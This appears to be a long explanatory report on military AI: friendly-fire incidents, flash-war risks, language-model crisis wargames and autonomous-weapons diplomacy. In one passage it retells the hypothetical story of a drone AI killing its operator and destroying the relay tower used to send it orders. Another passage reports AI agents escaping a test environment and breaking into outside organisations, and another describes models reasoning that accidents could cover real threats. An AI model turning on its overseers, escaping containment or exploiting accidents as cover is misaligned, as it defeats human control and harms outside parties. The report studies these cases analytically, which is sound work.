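Britain's response to the Tornado's loss was mostly technical. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The RAF inquiry and the commander who reviewed it recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, an IFF check after each take-off and closer coordination of airspace.

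The US Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the Patriot, and the Army changed its procedures. According to Brookings, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. They can still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. The new rule therefore helps only if the computer recognises an aircraft as an aircraft. It had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the same errors today would put both aircraft in categories for which crews normally use automatic mode.

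The Lohatlha inquiry's findings called for better inspection of guns and gave South Africa little reason to limit automation. The Kuwait shootdown did little harm to relations between the US and Kuwaiti governments, surely partly because all six crew members survived. In its announcement, CENTCOM thanked Kuwait's forces for their support.

On 4 December 2026 the United States lost another fighter, an F-16, near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot survived. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that two days later CENTCOM attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would now say "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The investigation continues.

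## Could autonomous weapons start or widen a war by accident?

As far as anyone knows, no war has started because automated weapons reacted to each other, but it could happen. In 2003, Patriot crews fired on allies, who had good reason to believe the deaths were a mistake. A rival whose ship is fired on by mistake may instead shoot back, and if both sides' weapons are automated, the exchange can begin before anyone has decided to fight. Military analysts use the term "flash war" for fighting that starts or grows because automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. Most of the evidence comes from wargames and simulations, which are better at showing how such a war could begin than how likely it is.

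### A minute in a disputed strait

Suppose two hostile navies, North and South, patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats that carry missiles. During a tense week, both navies set their boats to defend themselves and to fire back at any attacker. North also has a crewed frigate 18 kilometres from South's boats. The missiles fly at about 300 metres per second.

| Time | What happens | What could stop it |
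|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A false radar echo appears on one of North's boats, and its software classifies the echo as an incoming missile | A second kind of sensor, such as an infrared camera, that has to confirm the missile |
| 2 seconds | The boat fires at the echo. It also launches a missile at the supposed attacker, a South boat 9 kilometres away | A rule that the boat may defend itself but needs a person's approval to attack a vessel |
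| 5 seconds | South's boats detect the launch, correctly this time, and share the alarm | A delay of a minute or two before any return fire at vessels, so that an officer can look |
| 7 seconds | South's boats launch missiles at North's boat and at the frigate, which their software treats as part of the same force | A rule that only a person may approve an attack on a crewed ship |
| 32 seconds | North's missile destroys the South boat, which has nobody on board | An order to the missile to destroy itself, if anyone has noticed the launch |
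| 67 seconds | A South missile hits the frigate and kills twelve sailors | The frigate's own defences |
| 4 minutes | Commanders in both capitals hear about the exchange | A call between the two navies before either orders another attack |

The false echo is the only malfunction, and every boat then follows its navy's instructions. If several of North's boats failed in the same way, it would look even more like a planned attack.

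A real missile launched from 9 kilometres away would arrive in 30 seconds, so a boat that waited a minute for permission to defend itself would be lost. A counterattack can usually wait, because sinking the launcher does not stop a missile that is already in the air. The least risky safeguard is therefore to automate the defence and leave the counterattack to people. Navies already let systems such as Phalanx shoot down missiles automatically, and the example assumes that they have automated much more than this.

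Competition might push militaries to hand decisions to machines. In an interview with Paul Scharre for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary. Work asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly.

Scharre compares a flash war to a stock market crash in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to each other and helped wipe out about $1 trillion in market value, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. Exchanges then adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share whose price moves too fast. Scharre points out that battlefields have none. Nobody has the authority to make two hostile navies pause, as an exchange can with its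 traders. Share prices also recovered most of their losses the same afternoon, whereas deaths in a flash war would be permanent.

### Misread signals and bad advice

Automated weapons could also widen a war by misreading a signal of restraint. Suppose that after the exchange, South's admiral orders the boats to turn away and switch off their radars. An officer on the other side might recognise this as an offer to stop fighting. Software that tracks threats might detect only the change of course and the loss of radar signals, which could also precede an ambush.

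An AI system could also contribute to escalation without controlling any weapon. For example, North's president might ask for options, and an AI system might summarise the reports and recommend bombing South's naval base. The president would be free to refuse, but the system would have selected the evidence and framed the choice. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily, could then lead the president to accept the recommendation.

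The best-known wargame on the first two dangers appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, to show the other side how determined they were. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals of de-escalation.

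The researchers called the study exploratory, and one wargame cannot show how often real forces would escalate by accident. Their conclusion about signals is also more a judgement than a measurement. The players' use of autonomy as a signal is still worrying. A rival might not notice the signal, since only the weapons' orders may have changed. A navy that had loosened its controls to look determined would then have taken on the risk of accidental escalation without sending the message it intended.

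### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the newer evidence concerns AI that makes or recommends decisions, because researchers can easily put a language model in charge of an imaginary country. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had the same model run all eight countries in each simulation, which covered 14 days. The countries had partly conflicting goals and could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, one of them peaceful, and ran each combination ten times.

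All five models escalated at the start, sometimes in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but about 7% of those taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete.

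In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and got far more alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

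Payne also built in accidents. The game occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive action and told only that leader. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and an accident turned it into all-out war. One of those choices was a set of strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that if its opponent mistook an accident for a deliberate move, the accident could provide cover for a real threat.

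This study comes closer to an accidental widening of war than the other language-model studies do, but the game's rules explain much of the result. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of causing one. At 10%, twenty such actions would produce at least one accident 88% of the time. The game hid accidents from opponents, whereas real governments can phone each other to explain, although they may not be believed. The game also gave territory to whichever side escalated further in a turn, and a side could win by gaining enough territory. Deadlines also affected the result, as GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

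Other studies found much less escalation. In Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing invented international disputes could negotiate, match the other side or escalate, and they escalated once in more than 700 decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers on nuclear policy from eight models. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

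The figures of 95% and under 2% exaggerate the difference in behaviour. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn, and a game counted towards the 95% if it included at least one nuclear strike. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each of 30 decisions would use them in about 45% of games. That is still far below 95%, and the remaining difference could come from the models, the scenarios or the rules.

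League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes from the rules of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players found ways to end the crisis, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after that country was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they let the players write their own moves, whereas Payne had them choose from a menu. They therefore do not claim to know which difference between the studies mattered.

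### What can a simulation show?

A simulation can show that a chain of events is possible, and it can isolate a cause if researchers change only one thing. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same nine rounds of worsening conflict and asked them to decide only the tenth, in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

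A model's advice can also change when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, reordering the options each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know how much the answer varied.

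Simulations cannot show how often a real crisis would end in war. The models don't face the consequences of war, and there are no records of leaders' decisions in a nuclear war to check them against. Running more simulations does not solve this. League and Dawson compare it to repeatedly weighing a steak with a thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. Their models also sometimes seemed to repeat history instead of reasoning. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened.

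Comparisons with people are useful but rare. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but this depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. These studies also don't test whether a president would follow the models' advice.

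### What did Petrov add?

The standard example of a useful human check comes from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than the five missiles the system had shown.

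*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. That may be too strong, because he did not control any missiles, and his superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch. But he stopped the false alarm at the earliest point, when it was easiest to stop.

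Petrov's example carries over poorly to the strait. He had minutes to think, while an officer watching North's boat would have had seconds. Petrov's general knowledge also gave him reason to doubt the alarm. In a disputed strait during a tense week, an officer would expect a single missile from an enemy boat, and so might confirm the machine's mistake. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes had correct data and still believed they were seeing the attack they expected.

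A future officer in Petrov's position might also trust the machine more. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias at the US Military Academy than among the general public, and suggests that training can reduce it further. The content of the training matters, though, since the Patriot crews were trained to trust the system.

Petrov's case is a better model for decisions made after the first minute. An admiral who hears four minutes later that a frigate has been hit has time to ask why South would attack with a few boats and then stop. A president with an AI-written recommendation has even more time. Automation could help them. The Texas article points out that software that detects a launch sooner gives people longer to consider whether the alarm is real.

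### Why a clash might not become a war

Many people doubt that machines could drag countries into a war, because leaders would still decide what to do after the first shots. The Texas article argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that armed forces want reliable weapons they can control. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the article, states that fear losing their nuclear weapons to a surprise attack will be the most tempted to automate, because they have the most to gain from a faster response.

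This argument is good for nuclear launches but weaker for small boats and drones, which those promises do not cover and whose loss navies can tolerate. A leader's firm control over nuclear weapons would not have stopped anything that happened in the first 67 seconds of the example.

Countries may also find the loss of an uncrewed machine easier to forgive. On 20 June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft had no crew. President Donald Trump approved retaliatory strikes but then called them off, saying that killing people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. His explanation supports the argument, but his initial approval of the strikes shows that the loss of a drone can still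 bring two countries close to further fighting.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested the idea with experimental wargames. Teams of military officers responded to the same shootdown, but some were told the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. According to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, a summary of a talk at Boston University, every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a retaliatory strike, and no team that lost a drone did. This is unusually clear evidence because the games differed only in whether the aircraft had a crew. However, the officers did not have to face voters or a humiliated government.

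However, Lin-Greenberg also finds that states use drones more readily in disputes because losing one is less serious, as MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* explains. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons will make small clashes between major powers more common, and that some of these will grow. If drones made clashes five times as common and halved the chance that each became a war, the overall risk of war would still be two and a half times as high, though nobody has good estimates of either number.

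Restraint also depends on whether people are hurt. South could accept the loss of its boat, but North lost twelve sailors, and their deaths are no easier to forgive if the missile came from an uncrewed boat. Lin-Greenberg's result is about attacks on machines, so it provides little evidence about how states respond when machines kill people. Escalation is most likely where uncrewed weapons operate close to crewed ships, aircraft or bases, as they do today.

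### Would anyone know that AI had caused it?

At first, both sides would probably see an enemy attack. North would know that South's missile had killed its sailors, and South would know that North had fired first, but neither fact would reveal the false radar echo. The only evidence of the echo would be in the records of North's boat, and those might be at the bottom of the strait unless the boat had sent them to shore.

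North's engineers might find the error within days. North's government could then admit it, which might help end the fighting, or hide it to avoid blame. South would have reason to doubt an admission, since a software error is also a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack. Each navy could check its own software but not the other's. An agreement to share information about such incidents would help only if the two sides had made it beforehand.

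Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a story for a military journal in which the United States and China fight a limited nuclear war in 2024. Even the leaders who authorised the war are not sure what caused it, and historians are confident only that neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. This uncertainty is realistic. If software supplied only a warning or a recommendation and a person then gave the order, everybody would remember the order rather than the software's part in it.

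People would probably be more likely to recognise AI's part in starting a conflict if the fighting stopped quickly, so the most damaging accidents could be the hardest to recognise as accidents. After a brief clash, investigators could compare records and might establish that a machine had started it. In a growing war, both governments would have stronger reasons to blame each other, and new attacks would soon matter more than the first one.

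## How have the public and governments reacted so far?

Most people polled oppose autonomous weapons, and about 100 governments want binding rules, but there is little evidence that battlefield incidents caused either. A majority in international surveys already disapproved of the weapons before the Libyan case became news, and the number of states that vote for UN resolutions on the subject has hardly changed since 2023. In November 2026, three months after The New York Times reported on the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, a treaty conference in Geneva agreed only to keep working on a text. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of news coverage or internet searches across the incidents, so it is harder to judge how much attention each one got.

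### What people say when asked

Polls on autonomous weapons mostly measure whether people disapprove of the weapons when a pollster describes them. Disapproving in a poll takes less effort than raising the issue unprompted or acting on it, such as by signing a petition or changing a vote.

The best-known polls come from the market research company Ipsos, which ran two for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty. At the end of 2018, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Two years later, 62% across 28 countries were opposed and 21% were in favour. An Ipsos poll from 2017 had found 56% opposed across 23 countries. The list of countries changed each time, so the apparent rise may not be real. Of those opposed in 2020, about two-thirds said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed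 to kill, and about half said nobody would be accountable.

Many respondents may never have thought about the subject until they were polled, since the questionnaire explained what the weapons were before asking for an opinion. The last of these polls ended about three months before the UN published its report on Libya, so the majority against autonomous weapons did not depend on an incident. These polls cannot show whether later incidents made that majority larger or more determined.

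The political scientist Michael Horowitz used two survey experiments on Americans, published in 2016, to test how firm such opinions are. Earlier surveys had asked about autonomous weapons without any context. Horowitz first gave randomly chosen groups different information, and opposition depended heavily on what they were told. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more supportive if they read that the weapons would protect American troops.

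In a real war, people usually learn both that autonomous weapons are dangerous and that a rival has them. After a report that Russia has tested autonomous drones on a Ukrainian city, for example, some will want a ban and others will want their own side to catch up. Horowitz's experiments measured immediate answers to short texts, years before any of the cases in Ukraine, so they do not show which reaction is more common after an actual attack. A better test would ask similar groups the same questions before and after a major incident. It would start with an open question, such as what worries people most about AI, to see how many mention weapons without being prompted.

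One small measure of public action is a Care2 petition started after the Zaporizhzhia deaths, which had about 19,000 signatures in late August 2026. That is roughly the number of people Ipsos interviewed in two weeks for its 2020 poll. The petition was still new and on only one website, but signing takes less than a minute and commits nobody to anything further.

### The drone that never killed its operator

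In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a memorable story about a military AI, but the events in it did not happen. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator had to approve each attack. The operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders.

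The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* reports that Hamilton told the society he had misspoken, and that the simulation was a hypothetical example from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. By 2 June an Air Force spokesperson had denied that any such simulation took place. The War Zone pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at one base, but Hamilton's correction is hard to explain if the test was real.

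The simulation never took place, and nobody was hurt. But the story describes an AI that works against the people in charge of it to get what its training rewarded, which is much closer to what AI safety researchers fear than anything that happened in Libya, Ukraine or Gaza.

The real attacks took longer to become news:

| Story | When it happened | When the public heard | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
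| Kargu-2 drones in Libya | 2020 | March 2021, with headlines from late May | No confirmed death from an autonomous attack |
| US Air Force drone that "killed" its operator | Never | May and June 2023 | None |
| Ukrainian test near Bakhmut | About 2024 | June 2026 | Russian soldiers, in uncertain numbers |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | July 2026 | August 2026 | Three civilians |
| AI agents that broke into outside systems | Summer 2026 | July and August 2026 | Intrusions at several organisations, no reported injuries |

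The AI agents in the last row were general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking skills. Rebecca Gordon's essay *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), republished by Foreign Policy In Focus on 1 September, describes how two experimental OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Anthropic's Claude had broken into at least three other organisations in a similar test.

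Gordon's essay is meant to alarm people about drones, but it opens with the break-ins, which suggests she thought they made a better opening than the deaths. She then asks readers to imagine armed agents escaping their constraints, and says this is already happening in Ukraine. That overstates the Zaporizhzhia case, in which the drone was heading for a place its operators had chosen.

It is plausible but unproven that the imaginary drone got more attention than the real ones. One essay is weak evidence about what the public noticed. The New York Times ran articles about both Hugging Face and Zaporizhzhia on 24 August, and comparing their readership would help, but newspapers rarely publish such figures. Google Trends shows a search term's popularity relative to its own peak and to other terms, not the number of searches, and a phrase like "killer robot" would mix up several of these stories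 with films. A researcher could avoid some of these problems by counting articles about each event in a fixed set of newspapers over the first month.

Specialists have become more interested. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that since 2023 policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI as a whole, not only autonomous weapons. The excitement about AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 explains that timing at least as well as any battlefield event.

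### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Autonomous weapons became a major news story in the United States in early 2026 because of a contract. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the policy behind it. The 2025 National Security Strategy promised that America would dominate autonomous weapons, and in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo on speeding up the military's use of AI. The memo directed the Pentagon to buy AI models on terms that allowed any lawful use, with no further limits set by the supplier.

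Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, wanted to keep contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that today's best AI models are not reliable enough to power such weapons, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not object to the weapons in principle. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

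Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it only wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

If both meant what they said, the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted almost the same thing in practice and disagreed about who should decide. The disagreement still mattered because the Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons after a review by senior officials. "All lawful purposes" would therefore include them if the officials approved, while Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless.

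When Anthropic did not give way, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. The air campaign against Iran, in which the military reportedly used Claude, began on 28 February.

People responded to this story that weekend by downloading Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States. It passed ChatGPT, whose maker OpenAI had just reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. No drone strike is known to have had a comparable effect on people's behavior. But the downloads may not reflect concern about autonomous weapons. Many users may have cared more about surveillance of Americans, or may simply have sided with a company against Trump. Installing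 an AI product is also nearly the opposite of a backlash against AI. And because the dispute was about weapons that did not exist yet, it drew attention to autonomous weapons but little to anyone already killed by one.

### Do UN votes change after an incident?

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has voted on the subject every year since. Its First Committee, where all member states debate disarmament, votes first each autumn. If incidents changed governments' views, one might expect support for the resolutions to rise after the worst revelations.

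| Committee vote | States in favour | What had become public since the previous vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | The first vote, more than two years after the headlines about Libya |
| November 2024 | 161 | Reports on the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza |
| November 2025 | 156 | Reports on the Israeli military's use of commercial AI and cloud services |
| October 2026 | 163 | The Minab school strike and both Ukrainian disclosures |

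The 2026 total reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* is seven higher than the year before and one lower than in 2023. Changes of this size mean very little, because which states are present for a vote can affect the total as much as a year of war. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the 2024 total rose from 161 to 166 when the full Assembly confirmed the committee's decision a month later, because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada also recorded votes in favour. At the same stage in 2023, the total fell from 164 to 152.

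Support also had little room to grow because it was so high from the start. Only five states voted against the first resolution. Computer Weekly lists them as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, while China, Iran, Israel, Turkey and four others abstained. Three states voted against and 13 abstained in 2024, and five voted against and eight abstained in 2025.

A vote in favour commits a government to almost nothing, because these resolutions are not binding. The 2025 resolution called on states to work towards completing the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The United States voted for the first resolution, yet Human Rights Watch (2024) lists it with India, Israel and Russia among the military powers that have used the consensus rule to delay a treaty.

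States have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since May 2014. Any member can block a decision there, so the talks are a harder test of whether governments have changed their minds. The first chance for a decision after the Libyan case made headlines came about half a year later, in December 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that the talks' failure bitterly disappointed campaigners, although some people thought it might turn out to be the best opportunity in years for effective international action. A spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots said technology was beginning to outpace the talks, and Brazil's ambassador said much the same in Geneva almost five years later.

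### The November 2026 conference

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new law on autonomous weapons. Guterres set a deadline of 2026 for concluding a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was the last realistic chance to begin work on one on time.

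Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 supporters, and Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) put the number at around 100. The CCW has 128 members, so 86 votes would have been enough under a two-thirds rule.

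Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the conference because of a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the delegates had to work informally all week. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who said many delegations see the EU as hypocritical because it speaks up about Ukraine and is relatively silent about Gaza. If he is right, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza made it harder for diplomats to discuss autonomous weapons, even though they supplied the evidence about them.

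*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news reports match the article's main points.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same text with every important part in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed, and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
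| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly set out existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A protocol is an addition to the treaty that binds the states that accept it. An "instrument" could be a protocol, but it could also be a political declaration or a list of recommendations. "Elaborate" commits states to work on a text, but not to negotiate a treaty. By the end, the states that wanted a treaty had given up both words, along with any mention of prohibitions.

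Russia was the most open opponent. It rejected the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" even after the majority had stopped insisting on a binding outcome. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that claiming to have no authority to concede was a tactic to pressure everyone else into conceding.

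Reuters also names the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules on a short timetable. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the United States opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a ban. Løvold describes the American and Russian delegations as jointly weakening the text bit by bit. According to the Associated Press, the motive is that countries with advanced weapons programmes want more freedom to develop them.

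Some states think the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and need at most clarification, which is why drafts during the week referred to codifying the law and adding rules only where necessary. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, used both Ukrainian cases to argue against this view three days before the conference. International criminal law usually requires that somebody intended a particular attack. In Zaporizhzhia, he writes, the operators selected a category of target and not a victim, so it is hard to say who intended the three deaths. Once jamming cuts a drone off from its operators, only what they did before the launch can count towards their liability.

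The argument fits Bakhmut, where the drones reportedly had a whole area to search, better than it fits an attack on a petrol station. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilian objects, with or without AI. A government that opposes a treaty could therefore cite the Zaporizhzhia deaths as a case of Russia ignoring existing law.

Reactions to the result depended on what people had hoped for. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, presented it as proof that diplomacy can still deliver concrete results in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement but admitted that one could focus on what it lacked. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states had put off the problem for two more years.

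States will now work on the text in 2027 and 2028. They still have to decide what it will prohibit, if anything, and whether it will be binding. Any one of them can block the result. Guterres, who set the 2026 deadline, leaves office at the end of December.

The alternative is a treaty outside the CCW. Rauf compares this to the Oslo Process, in which governments that had failed to get a cluster bomb ban through the CCW negotiated their own and adopted it in 2008. He thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on whether the next two years bring any results and whether the majority is willing to act. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country without it, and neither has joined the cluster bomb ban.

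### Did any incident change a government's position?

No government appears to have publicly changed its position on a treaty because of a particular attack. The best opportunity came just after the Zaporizhzhia story. Eleven days after it appeared, a group of government experts adopted its final report on autonomous weapons by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Løvold considers that report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. Governments had very little time to reconsider before the report was adopted, but the same countries still objected at the November conference, almost three months after the article.

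The day after the article appeared, the UN and the Red Cross called for urgent rules. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Despite the timing, the call may not have been a response to the article. Nothing in the call is known to refer to Zaporizhzhia, and the two organisations had made a similar appeal in 2023. The expert group was also about to finish its work, which would have been a good reason to speak up that week anyway.

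In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and 14 months later 98 states supported a binding agreement. Both Ukrainian disclosures came between those dates. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the first covered states that endorsed a specific text, while the second covered all those that wanted binding rules in general, at a conference that had to decide whether to start negotiations. In addition, 70 states had already joined a statement on the subject in 2022. The war may have made some governments more determined, but these figures cannot show that. Interviews with delegates, or the instructions that their capitals sent them before and after August, would be much better evidence.

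Incidents have given supporters of a treaty evidence to cite. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper for the conference, the ICRC says that autonomous weapons are already a reality. This answers the old objection that it is too early to regulate them. But most of the people who use such evidence already wanted a treaty, and the states that could block one were not persuaded.

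The clearest change of position was the United States' shift away from supporting UN resolutions on military AI. It voted for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but two years later it opposed two other resolutions on military AI, including one on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control (Arms Control Today, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). A new president and the strategy of dominating autonomous weapons explain this shift better than any accident does.

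The war in Ukraine influenced that strategy by demonstrating what drones can do. Hegseth has argued that the United States should have more of them, calling them the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation and pointing out that they caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine.

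## Why has the alarm been limited?

The weak response to AI on the battlefield probably has several causes, which differ from case to case. In Libya and near Bakhmut, outsiders could not confirm what the drones had done. In Gaza and Minab, the deaths were well established, but people mostly blamed the governments that had ordered the attacks. None of these cases involved a weapon turning against the people in charge of it, which is closer to the kind of event that people worried about advanced AI fear. There are too few cases to say how much each cause contributed.

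Most people tell pollsters that they oppose autonomous weapons, and many were alarmed about AI in general in September 2026. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, describes weeks of rising panic about an AI apocalypse, with warnings from industry whistleblowers and politicians such as Bernie Sanders. The panic was about future AI, even though the New York Times had reported the drone deaths in Zaporizhzhia less than a month earlier.

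### Did people get used to it?

Normalisation could explain the weak response if autonomy reached the battlefield in steps too small to shock anyone. Cruise missiles were already navigating by stored pictures of the terrain in the 1980s. A drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres seems a modest advance on that, and letting it pick its target as well seems another small step. Sparrow compares the Zaporizhzhia drone with weapons that armies already had, such as the Harpy and an American anti-ship missile that picks out the most valuable ship when fired in the general direction of a group.

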